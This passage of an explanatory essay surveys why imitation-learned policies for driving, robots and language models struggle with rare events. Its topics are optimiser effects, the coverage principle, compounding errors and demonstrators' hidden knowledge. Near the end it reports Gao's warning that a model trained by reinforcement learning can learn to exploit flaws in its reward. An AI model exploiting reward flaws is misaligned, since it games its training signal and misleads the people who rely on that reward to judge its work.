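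An event ten times rarer would need 100 times as many steps. In a long tail, the share not yet learned therefore shrinks more slowly than the missing mass. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rank the rare examples so that the $i$-th has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, and find that the unlearned share falls as $T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$. This exponent is half the one for missing mass in a tail of the same shape. At $\beta = 1.25$, cutting the unlearned share to a tenth takes 10 billion times as much data, while cutting the missing mass to a tenth takes 100,000 times as much.

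Liu and Feng (2022) reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, without building a particular network. They divide the training data into normal events, whose gradients cancel out on average, and rare safety-critical events, which carry all the useful information. They also assume that squared gradients are about equally large in both groups. Under these assumptions, if a fraction $p$ of events are rare, a gradient estimate from all the data has at least $1/p$ times the variance of one that sets the contribution of normal events to zero. At $p = 10^{-6}$, the variance is at least a million times as large.

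The signal from an event also shrinks as the event gets rarer, because the event contributes to the average gradient in proportion to $p$. The ratio of the squared signal to the variance therefore falls as $p^2$, and the number of examples needed to see the signal rises as $1/p^2$, as in Mobileye's derivation, except that here $d$ does not reduce the number. Liu and Feng conclude that safety-critical events remain hard to learn even with enough data. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), the published version of their paper, describes the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. Rarity there means the number of zeros in the probability ($r = -\log_{10} p$), so exponential growth in $r$ is the same factor of $1/p$.

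As Liu and Feng note, the assumption that gradients are equally large on normal and rare events is most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Later, the network predicts normal events well, so the gradients on those events shrink unless several actions are equally reasonable.

### How far the bound reaches

The Mobileye bound depends heavily on $d$, which is the dimension of the input in the construction. Once $d$ reaches $1/p$, a million in the example, the bound is only $1/p$ steps. Any learner has to wait about that long to see the event at all, so the bound implies no additional delay. A layer of a large network may have thousands of dimensions and the whole network billions of parameters, and the derivation does not show which of these numbers to use for $d$.

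The required number of steps also depends on how ambiguous routine driving is. If one of the two labels on the common example were right 99% of the time instead of 50%, the variance of the noise would be about 25 times smaller, and so would the number of steps. Much of driving is closer to the 99% case. On an empty straight road, for example, most drivers keep going straight.

A more basic problem is that the random walk in the noise calculation describes training only before the network's hidden units have specialised. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a good network exists for their data, and in that network the hidden units responsible for rare examples switch off whenever the common example appears. These units pass no gradient while they are off, so the common example can no longer disturb their weights. The derivation doesn't establish how long the units take to specialise, and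 the post reports no training runs that might show it.

The post's phrase "information-theoretic limits" is also too strong. Each rare example in the construction always has the same label, so a lookup table could learn it from one recording. The slow rate comes from SGD, and a different optimiser might avoid it.

To show that real systems improve this slowly, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the Chinchilla law for language models and give its exponent as below 0.1. At an exponent of 0.1, a hundredfold reduction in error would take $10^{20}$ times as much data. But Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, who introduced the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted an exponent of about 0.28 for data. The older scaling law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) has an exponent just under 0.1. With 0.28, a hundredfold reduction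 in the part of the loss that more data can remove takes about 14 million times as much data. That is still slow, but it does not match the $T^{-0.1}$ that the derivation gives for a heavy tail.

Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since the post ends by directing readers to its own workaround, but that doesn't make the algebra wrong. The signal-to-noise argument gives good reason to expect trouble learning rare events when routine behaviour is ambiguous and the optimiser is plain SGD. It does not establish that real driving models need $1/p^2$ examples.

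### Why Adam learns infrequent words faster

Most developers of language models use the optimiser *Adam* rather than plain SGD. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and divides the parameter's step by the square root of that average. A parameter whose gradients are usually tiny therefore takes steps of about the same size as any other.

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) traces much of Adam's advantage over stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to infrequent words. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and grouped the words to be predicted by frequency, with each group covering about a tenth of the data. Adam improved on every group, while SGD made little or no progress on the groups with the least frequent words.

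Kunstner and colleagues produced the same gap with images. They took a standard set of handwritten digits, with ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and added around 10,000 new classes of five images each by stamping a small barcode in the corner of existing images. Half of the data now belonged to rare classes. Adam made progress on both halves, but gradient descent made almost none on the rare classes.

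These runs used the whole dataset at every step, so no random sampling was involved. Noise of the kind in the Mobileye argument cannot explain them. Kunstner and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which each class $k$ has its own parameter $w_k$, a frequency $\pi_k$ and a loss of $\tfrac12 w_k^2$. Gradient descent on the average loss, with step size $\alpha$, gives

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)}.$$

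With $\alpha = 1$, the error on a class that makes up a tenth of the data falls to a tenth of its starting value in 22 steps. The same reduction takes 2.3 million steps for a class that makes up a millionth of the data. A larger step size doesn't solve this, because it soon makes training unstable for the frequent classes. *Sign descent*, a simplified stand-in for Adam, uses only the direction of each gradient, so its updates don't depend on the class frequency $\pi_k$.

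Kunstner and colleagues also proved a version of this for the log loss. When every class has its own input, unrelated to the others, the loss on class $k$ falls as $1/(\pi_k t)$ under gradient descent and as $e^{-ct}$ under sign descent, where $c$ is the number of classes. Gradient descent therefore needs time proportional to $1/p$ rather than $1/p^2$, and sign descent learns rare classes as fast as common ones. The proof treats training as continuous in time. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) studies the same advantage without this simplification, in a model where raising one class's probability still leaves less for the others. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that gradient descent scales worst with vocabulary size when the $k$-th most common word has frequency proportional to $1/k$ (Zipf's law).

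These results are encouraging for a driving company, but they have two limits. First, the experiments mostly measure how well the optimiser fits the training data, and a model can memorise five barcoded pictures without learning anything useful about a sixth, though Kunstner and colleagues saw similar patterns on held-out text. Second, the experiments test rare outputs, such as a word or a label. A driving policy that encounters a mattress has to produce an ordinary output, braking, in a rare situation, and the parameters that recognise the situation are deeper in the network. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that Adam may help there too, but they did not test it.

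The Adam optimizer itself makes models underestimate the probability of very rare outputs. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, follows a single rare token through training. The loss pushes the token's probability down a little on each step without it and up a lot on the occasional step with it. Under SGD, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. Adam divides each push by the recent size of the gradients, which is largest just after the token appears. This shrinks the upward push most and the later downward pushes less and less, so training settles at a probability that is too low, even with a smaller learning rate.

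For a token that arrives at regular intervals, and with Adam's momentum switched off, Kar derived the ratio of the learned probability to the true frequency. When the intervals are long it approaches

$$\frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the average gap between appearances divided by the length of the optimiser's memory. The ratio is 0.77 when the gap equals the memory and 0.03 when the gap is ten times as long. Tokens that arrive at random fare worse than this once gaps are long. With a memory of 20 steps and 4,096 tokens per step, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 for any token rarer than about one in 82,000.

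Kar then trained a small language model on artificial text whose true probabilities were known. With the 20-step memory, Adam typically gave rare tokens a probability about 7% of their frequency in the data. Lengthening the memory to 1,000 steps raised this to about 94%. Plain SGD fitted the true distribution better than either version of Adam, the reverse of the result on Wikipedia text. However, Kar's model is tiny, and large pretraining runs use millions of tokens per step, so only extremely rare tokens are vulnerable there. The problem is more likely to appear in fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations, with small batches and a short memory.

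### What maximum likelihood does well

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give the best theoretical case for optimism. They ask whether a model keeps enough probability on the responses that occur in its data. Write $\pi$ for the distribution the data came from, $\hat\pi$ for the trained model, $x$ for a prompt or situation and $y$ for a complete response. Their *coverage profile* is

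$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

the share of real responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too improbable. Low values are good, despite the name. If people give a certain answer 1% of the time and the model gives it 0.001% of the time, that answer counts as uncovered at $N = 1{,}000$ and below.

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so a few very large ratios can dominate it. The coverage profile depends only on how often large ratios occur. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin that lands heads with a small probability $p$. Maximum likelihood estimates $p$ as the share of heads in $n$ recorded flips. If $p$ is one in a million and $n$ is a million, there is a 37% chance that no heads are recorded. The estimate is then zero, which makes both the ratio for heads and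 the KL divergence infinite.

Chen and colleagues use two cases to show that the uncovered probability is still small. If $n$ is large compared with $1/p$, the recordings almost certainly contain enough heads to put the estimate above $p/2$, so the ratio is below 2 and nothing is uncovered. If $n$ is smaller than that, the model may miss heads entirely, but this leaves only a probability of $p$ uncovered, which in this case is at most about $1/n$. Either way, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the uncovered probability is no more than a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/n$.

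They prove that something similar holds for any family of models that contains the true distribution. Let $K(\alpha)$ be the number of representative models needed so that every model in the family is close to one of them, meaning that their log-probabilities never differ by more than $\alpha$. Then for $N$ of at least 8, the model with the highest likelihood satisfies, up to constant factors and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

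$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \lesssim \underbrace{\frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\log K(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\}}_{\text{fine term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\log K(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}_{\text{coarse term}},$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant.

The fine term measures how hard it is to tell apart models that differ only slightly. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because the log loss heavily penalises large underestimates. Each time a model gives a recorded response $1/N$ of its true probability, the model's log-likelihood falls by $\log N$ relative to that of the true distribution. A model that did this for many recorded responses could not have the highest likelihood. Raising $N$ from 10 to 10,000 divides the fine term by about four.

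The coarse term counts only models that differ by very large factors, and it is not multiplied by $1/\log N$. It is needed because of missing mass: two models can assign the same probability to every recorded response, and so have the same likelihood, but differ a millionfold on an unrecorded one. Chen and colleagues constructed families with $m$ parameters in which, at least half the time, the uncovered mass of the maximum-likelihood model is at least a constant times $m/n$, for every $N$ up to an enormous value. So no better proof can remove the coarse term for maximum likelihood in general. They also describe ways of selecting among models that improve on the theorem, but no selection method can recover what people would have done in an unrecorded situation if the answer is arbitrary.

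In the running example, a policy with one independent parameter for each kind of hazard would have $m/n = 10{,}000/1{,}000{,}000 = 1\%$. The missing mass, 0.37%, is of the same order of magnitude.

Coverage has a further advantage over cross-entropy, the average log loss, when responses are long. Chen and colleagues give a family of single-parameter models for which the KL divergence over a whole response of $H$ tokens is at least $H/(4n)$ with probability at least 1/4. The coverage bound for models of this type hardly depends on $H$. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the problem, while coverage at the end of training did not change with length. Within a single training run, coverage sometimes got worse while KL kept improving. A developer who watches only the average loss could therefore pick a checkpoint that has lost some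 rare responses.

In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) express the penalty on underestimates as a reward. They rewrite the gradient of the log loss so that the recorded token receives a reward of $1/\hat\pi$, which means a token to which the model gives 1% receives 100 times the reward of one to which it gives nearly 100%. This larger reward does not ensure that rare events are learned, because it applies to changes in the probability itself, while optimisers change the scores from which the network computes its probabilities. The push on those scores from one example never exceeds 1. A surprising event gets a push close to this maximum each time it occurs, but an event that occurs once in a million trips gets only one such push in those million trips.

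### Rare situations and rare responses

The two bodies of work are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua study how an optimiser handles rare situations, while the main theorem of Chen and colleagues describes what happens to rare responses if training has already found the model with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues also find a problem with SGD when it makes a single pass over the data. In their example, its coverage gets worse in proportion to the length of the response. Scaling each gradient to a similar size removes this dependence, which fits with the advantage Kunstner and colleagues found for Adam.

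The coverage profile also averages over situations. A hazard that arises on one trip in a million adds at most one in a million to $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, even if the policy gives the correct response no probability. With a million recordings, a theorem whose bound is of order $1/n$ cannot rule out such a failure. In the coin example, the uncovered mass stays small even with heads left uncovered, because heads are so rare. Ignoring them is reasonable for a gambler, but the company cares about heads if they mean a child running into the road.

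Response coverage is most useful when a system can try many responses and check them. In *Best-of-N* sampling, the model draws $N$ responses and a checker keeps the best one. If a programming model has a 1% chance of writing a correct solution, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one correct solution, which automatic tests can find. Chen and colleagues proved that Best-of-N falls short of a policy that does the task well by about the probability mass of that policy's responses that the model leaves uncovered at $N$. Reinforcement learning also benefits from coverage, since it can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes produces.

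Concentrating probability sometimes works better than spreading it widely. Wu and colleagues pretrained language models with modified versions of the log loss, some of which concentrated probability on the recorded token while others kept the distribution flatter. In models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, concentrating probability led to better mathematical reasoning after reinforcement learning. A flat distribution does not guarantee good coverage, because much of its probability may go to bad responses.

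A car that meets the mattress gets one attempt. Suppose every recorded driver braked for it, and the policy brakes half the time and accelerates the other half. The ratio for braking is 2, so braking counts as fully covered at every $N$ above 2, even though the policy fails half the time. Coverage measures whether a model gives good responses enough probability, and at large $N$ a model can have full coverage while still giving bad responses substantial probability. A language-model agent about to delete a database or send a payment also gets only one attempt, unless something checks the action before it takes effect. The bound from Foster and colleagues does apply to actions taken without a second try, but it grows with the worst possible harm.

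## Why are hazards scarcer in human demonstrations than in deployment?

The missing mass of 0.37% in the running example rests on the assumption that the company's fleet will meet each kind of hazard as often as the recorded drivers did. The fleet may well meet hazards more often than they did, for four reasons. Careful drivers avoid many hazards before they develop. The people who prepare the dataset may throw out trips that went wrong. The policy makes its own mistakes and ends up in situations that no recorded driver got into. Roads, vehicles and the area of operation also change after the recording stops.

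Suppose the fleet meets every kind of hazard five times as often as its demonstrators did. The recordings are the same as before, so about 3,680 of the 10,000 kinds are still missing from them. But each missing kind now has a chance of five in a million per trip, and the missing mass rises to

$$3{,}680 \times \frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.8\%.$$

About one trip in 54 now brings a hazard with no recorded example, up from one in 270, though this factor of five is only illustrative. If the demonstrators had met hazards as often as the fleet does, a million trips would have missed only about 67 kinds of hazard, and the missing mass would be 0.03%. The mismatch therefore makes the missing mass about 55 times as large. The company would not notice this from its data, because the Good–Turing estimate stays at 0.37%.

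### Careful drivers and discarded recordings

A driver who slows down beside a parked ice-cream van rarely has to brake for a child running out from behind it, so the recording usually shows a gentle drop in speed and no emergency. A policy that copies the drop in speed gets the same protection, which is an advantage of imitating careful people. But if it passes the van a little faster, it will have to brake for a child more often than the drivers did, with few examples of how to do so. The factor of five would arise if careful habits prevented four out of five hazards and the policy failed to learn those habits.

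Robot demonstrations have the same gap on a smaller scale. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that an optimal demonstration may never show the deviations from which errors grow fastest. A skilled operator keeps the gripper so close to the ideal path that the data contain no examples of returning it to that path.

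Hazards are also missing because people discard demonstrations in which they occurred. Zhang and colleagues list careful curation of expert data among the practices that seem essential to recent successes in robot imitation, and it keeps a clone from copying its demonstrators' mistakes. But a trip with a skid usually contains both the mistake and the recovery, so deleting the whole trip also removes the example of how to recover.

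Suppose the company's curators delete 90% of all trips that contain a hazard. Each kind of hazard now appears 0.1 times on average in the remaining data, so about 90% of the kinds are missing. The missing mass is then 0.90%, even if the fleet meets hazards no more often than the drivers did. Only about 905 kinds appear exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0.09%. The filter has more than doubled the missing mass and cut the estimate of it to a quarter of its earlier value. The company can restore the deleted trips if it kept the files, but it has no files of the emergencies that careful drivers prevented.

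### Changes after the recording

If 1,000 new kinds of hazard appear after the company finishes recording, each with the usual one-in-a-million chance per trip, they add 0.1 percentage points to the missing mass. More recordings from before then would not contain them. Moving into a new city also adds hazards that the recordings lack, but these may be common.

Other changes leave the scene looking the same but alter what an action does. A heavier vehicle takes longer to stop, so braking at the point that worked in the recordings is too late. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies an extreme version, in which the environment's response to actions may change arbitrarily after the demonstrations. The paper describes earlier methods as typically heuristic, dependent on strong assumptions about the change, or in need of access to the new environment during training. Its own guarantees hold for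 any change, but they require recordings from the new environment (without expert actions) and a policy that may abstain. Demonstrations from the old environment are not enough on their own, because they are equally consistent with every possible change.

### How one mistake leads to others

In ordinary prediction tasks, test cases come from the same source as training cases, and a wrong answer to one doesn't affect the next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed what goes wrong when developers make these assumptions about a policy, whose actions influence the situations it later faces. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a situation taken from the expert's trips, and let $H$ be the number of steps in a trip.

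1. The policy makes its first error at step $t$ with probability of about $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. Until then it has done what the expert would have done, so it has met the kind of situation it trained on.

2. After the error, it may be somewhere that no demonstration covers. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which makes $H-t+1$ wrong steps including the first.

3. Multiplying and adding up gives

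$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1),$$

which is about $\varepsilon H^2/2$ when errors are rare and never exceeds $H$.

A policy with an error rate of one in 100,000 decisions errs on about 1% of trips that are 1,000 decisions long. It would average 0.01 wrong actions per trip if it recovered immediately each time, and about 5, or 500 times as many, if it never recovered. Doubling the trip length would raise these averages to 0.02 and about 20.

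*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) states the general theorem that, for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, the clone's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $\varepsilon H^2$, which here is 10. The paper also reports that this excess does grow quadratically in some problems. In one, from earlier work on sequence prediction, a model predicts each output from the one before it. If its error rate is one in 1,000 when it receives the correct previous output, it should make one mistake in a sequence of 1,000, but by the paper's formula it can make about 284 when it has to use its own previous output.

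The cost of an error depends on whether anyone could still put it right. Ross and colleagues let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uH\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Drifting 20 centimetres within a lane has a tiny $u$. Pulling out in front of a lorry has a very large one. So recoverable mistakes need not compound, but the guarantee uses $\varepsilon'$, and demonstrations alone only measure $\varepsilon$. (DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues propose, collects the expert's answers in the policy's own situations.)

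The resulting covariate shift can put a car in a rare situation, such as straddling a lane line at motorway speed, even on a clear, empty road. The *Physical AI* survey gives a misaligned grasp as an example of the same problem in robots. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same analysis to language-model agents that learn from a stronger model's transcripts. For example, an agent that edits the wrong file may have to continue from a state that the stronger model would never have produced.

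### The worst case for any learner

The quadratic bound describes what can happen to a policy with a given error rate, but not whether a better algorithm would avoid the problem. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) set out to find what no algorithm could avoid. They noticed that in Ross and Bagnell's own example of quadratic loss, behaviour cloning would have learned the task perfectly from one demonstration.

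They consider a task with $|S|$ possible states, $H$ steps, $N$ demonstrations and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The policy is a lookup table with a separate entry for every state at every step, and the expert always does the same thing in the same entry. A clone copies the expert wherever a demonstration has been, so it can only go wrong in entries that no demonstration visited. At any one step, a state with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)^N$ to the expected missing mass, which is never more than about $0.37/N$. Adding up the states gives an error rate of order $|S|/N$, and putting that into $\varepsilon H^2$ gives a loss of at most order

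$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}.$$

The contribution $p(1-p)^N$ is largest when $p = 1/(N+1)$, and the running example of one-in-a-million hazards and a million trips matches this almost exactly. For a given number of kinds of hazard, the missing mass in the example is therefore about as large as it can be when the fleet meets hazards at the recorded rate.

Rajaraman and colleagues built their worst case in much the same way. Nearly all the states have probability $1/(N+1)$, and one common state has the remaining probability. The expert's action leads to a fresh state drawn from the same distribution, while in every state but one, any other action leads to a dead end that gives no reward for the rest of the trip. On problems like this, every learner must lose at least order $|S|H^2/N$, up to the maximum of $H$. This includes a learner that chooses its own actions and may ask the expert for the right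 one at every point. If it ever ignores the answer, it lands in the dead end and learns nothing more on that trip. It does best to follow the expert throughout, which only gives it another set of demonstrations.

With 10,000 states and 1,000 steps, a million demonstrations put $|S|H^2/N$ at 10,000, ten times the maximum possible loss on a trip, so the bound gives no guarantee. But the construction makes every mistake permanent, which is far harsher than most driving, and the learner in it doesn't know what its actions would do. For a learner that knows how the environment responds, Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm whose loss is at most of order $|S|H^{3/2}/N$, smaller by a factor of about 32 at 1,000 steps. The algorithm copies the expert in states that the demonstrations visited and uses knowledge of the environment to choose actions elsewhere, where maximum likelihood gives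 no basis for choosing.

### When longer trips cost nothing extra

The $H^2$ in these results has two sources. A longer trip gives the policy more chances to make its first error and leaves more steps to lose afterwards. Foster and colleagues dealt with each source separately to prove a bound of $R\log|\Pi|/n$, in which the length of the trip does not appear.

The proof uses the probability $\rho$ that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once during a whole trip. Until they first disagree, both take the same actions and so meet the same situations. So $\rho$ is the same whether the expert drives and the policy's choices are compared with the expert's, or the policy drives and the expert's choices are compared with the policy's. A trip with no disagreement goes as well as the expert's would, and any other trip loses at most $R$, the range of total reward, so the expected loss is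 at most $R\rho$. Maximum likelihood makes $\rho$ shrink in proportion to $\log|\Pi|/n$.

Trip length drops out under these conditions:

- The expert's policy belongs to the family of candidates, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, so that $\log|\Pi|$ doesn't grow with $H$. In a table with separate entries for each step it does grow, which is why there is no conflict with Rajaraman and colleagues.
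- $R$ stays fixed as trips get longer. If each step can add its own reward, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows linearly.

The condition on $R$ suits safety quite well, because a fatal crash is no worse on a long trip than on a short one. Shared parameters are also normal in practice. The guarantee weakens if the expert sometimes varies its actions. The loss can then shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$, and with rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as $H^2$.

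Foster and colleagues trained clones to make a simulated stick figure walk and to play the Atari game Beamrider, in episodes of 50 to 500 steps. After adjusting rewards for length, they found that longer episodes made the clones little or no worse, and slightly better in Beamrider. Longer episodes did make clones worse at closing brackets in the right order, and slightly worse at steering a toy car around obstacles. The researchers attribute this to longer versions of those tasks needing a more complex policy. In every case the expert was a neural network with the same architecture as the clone, so the clone was able to represent the expert's policy, which can't be guaranteed when the expert is a human driver.

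The horizon $H$ matters again without that condition. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the expert's trajectories with the model's using the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. It constructs families of models in which the best member is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, but maximum likelihood picks one at a distance of order $\varepsilon^2 H$. If the best member is at a distance of 0.0001 and there are 1,000 steps, the chosen one is at roughly 0.1. Replacing the log loss does not remove this factor of $H$ as long as the objective adds up separate losses for each step. A different kind of estimator would avoid it, but the paper also shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely, even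 for simple models.

An experiment in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Clones imitated experts that could see more of the environment, and the clones' errors grew strongly with the horizon. The paper suggests that a mismatch between the expert and the candidate policies may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations.

### Continuous actions

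A steering angle can take any value in a range, and a cloned policy will almost never match the driver's exactly. Turning the wheel by 2.0001 degrees when the driver turned it by 2 counts as an error in the previous results, so $\varepsilon$ is effectively 1 and their bounds are useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures the size of the error instead of its frequency, and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion.

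They restrict attention to systems that look easy. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so a small change in the situation changes its action only a little. The system is *exponentially stable*, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly, both with no control and with the expert in control. They also require the learned policy to be simple: it must be smooth, respond only to the current state and add no noise or the same noise everywhere. Even then, there are problems in which the loss in use is at least of order

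$$\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; c\right\},$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is an error on the expert's own data that some algorithm can achieve from $n$ demonstrations, and $c$ is a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. Since the result concerns the form of the policy, it applies however the learner uses the demonstrations, including methods that also know the rewards.

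The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information for the learner to tell which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would imitate the expert poorly. A learner that imitates well will destabilise at least one of the worlds, and small deviations there will grow at every step. In a simulation of such a system, random or zero inputs did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because their errors never built up.

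Several changes weaken the result. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, errors compound only to a limited extent under plain behaviour cloning. More complex policies can also avoid the problem in this construction, for example by committing to several actions at a time, which is known as *action chunking*. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a cloning error can grow as fast as $2^H$ and that predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states reduces the growth. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if disturbances need not die away by themselves, there are systems in which errors grow exponentially under any method limited to expert demonstrations. A car with the steering wheel held still does not return to its lane, so it lacks the strong stability that helps in the easier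 case. Cars are not necessarily among the bad cases, though, because the proof uses specially constructed systems.

Many developers avoid continuous actions by sorting them into bins and predicting the bin. This leaves a small rounding error at each step that more demonstrations do not remove. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) proved that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy satisfies a strong smoothness condition, meaning that it gives each action nearly the same probability in similar situations. They also showed that ordinary smoothness isn't enough, because the effect can still grow exponentially when a smooth policy imitates a smooth expert.

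### What separates these results

| Result | Main conditions | Growth with trip length $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Known error rate on the expert's trips, no assumption about recovery | At most $H^2$ |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Separate table entry for each step, permanent mistakes in the worst case | $H^2$ |
| Foster and colleagues | Expert among the candidates and deterministic, shared parameters, fixed range of total reward | None |
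| Rohatgi and colleagues | Expert not among the candidates | Distance from the expert grows as $H$ in bad cases |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, unknown response to actions, simple policy | Exponential in bad cases, up to a ceiling |

The theorems are consistent with one another, and the disagreement is about which conditions hold in practice. Language models come closest to the conditions of Foster and colleagues because they output discrete tokens and use the same parameters at every step, although no model exactly matches the people who wrote its training text. Driving and robotics are further from those conditions because movements are continuous and demonstrators can see things that the sensors miss.

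Most of the pessimistic results describe worst cases, and ordinary systems can do much better. *Physical AI* notes that policies trained on fixed sets of human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not. It advises developers to check data coverage, training choices and changes in conditions before blaming a failure on imitation itself. The optimistic theorem is less reassuring about hazards, because it removes only the penalty for long trips and its bound still grows with the worst possible harm.

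### Knowledge that the recordings do not show

A demonstrator often acts on information that the model lacks. Leo Gao, in the forum post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, argues that a clone will then copy the person's confidence without having the person's grounds for it. Write $x$ for what the model observes and $z$ for what only the demonstrator knows. The policy that fits the recordings best is

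$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,\pi_E(a \mid x, z).$$

Sampling an action from this policy is the same as guessing $z$ from how often each value occurs and then acting as if the guess were correct.

Suppose a parked van blocks the cameras' view at a junction, but a human driver can lean forward and see past it. The driver goes when the road is clear, which is 95% of the time, and waits when a car is coming. A policy that perfectly imitates the driver's choices from the camera images goes 95% of the time whether or not a car is coming, so it pulls out in front of one on 4.75% of its visits to the junction. A policy that always takes the most probable action does so on 5%. With a blocked view, the sensible action is to creep forward until the cameras can see, but no recorded driver did this because none needed to.

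More data from the same drivers would not help. Even if the junction is one of the most common situations in the recordings, with no missing mass, the clone will still converge on going 95% of the time. The demonstrators' extra knowledge let them stay safe without taking the cautious action, so that action is missing from the data.

Gao's main example is asking questions. A person who has information the model lacks will rarely ask for it, and a model trained to imitate that person will ask just as rarely. Developers could in principle supply everything the demonstrator knew, but this is impractical because people rely on so much unstated information, and the model gives no warning when something is missing. A policy that receives its own past actions as input may even treat them as evidence about the situation. For example, a human driver would have pulled out only if the road was clear,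 so a policy that has pulled out can infer that the road was clear.

The problem can arise even when the model and its demonstrators can observe the same things. Gao also describes an environment with a calculator that carries a small penalty for each use. A model will use the calculator too seldom if it is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators, and too often if it is better. Knowing more than the demonstrators is generally less dangerous than knowing less, since the model mostly wastes effort collecting information it then ignores, though this can also make it look less capable than it is.

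"Miscalibrated" means something different here than in Kalai and Vempala's work on hallucination. A clone can be perfectly calibrated about what people would say or do next but badly calibrated about its own knowledge. The two accounts are complementary, since the missing mass explains why a language model hasn't learned many birthdays, and hidden knowledge helps explain why it outputs one anyway. People who write down a birthday usually know it, and people who don't know it seldom write that they don't. Gao considers hallucination in GPT-2 and GPT-3 an instance of this problem and expects it to persist in superhuman models trained the same way.

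Reinforcement learning encourages a model to ask when it is unsure, because overconfident actions earn less reward. Gao warns that the model can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward. Gao thinks that whether a system trained by cloning and then reinforcement learning has both problems or neither depends on details such as how far the later training is allowed to move it from the clone. The usual penalty for moving away from the clone applies to corrections of overconfidence as it does to any other change, so it also makes it harder for the model to learn when to ask.

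## How often will the gap show in use, and can testing find it first?

If the company's fleet makes 1,000,000 trips a week, a missing mass of 0.37% per trip means about 3,700 expected encounters a week with kinds of hazard that no demonstration contained, or about one every three minutes. If the fleet meets hazards five times as often as the recorded drivers did, the number rises to about 18,000. Real fleets are not far from this scale. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, roughly 357,000 a week.

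The policy may still handle one of these encounters correctly, using what it learned from similar hazards. If it does so nine times in ten, the fleet has about 370 failures a week. For the fleet to have only one failure a year, the policy would have to act correctly in all but one of about 190,000 encounters with hazards that nobody had demonstrated.

The fleet also encounters the missing kinds of hazard quickly. Each of the 3,680 comes up about once a week somewhere in the fleet, so the cars meet about 2,300 of them in the first week and will most likely have met them all after ten weeks. The company could have learned about these hazards by recording ten times as many trips, but instead it learns about them with passengers on board.

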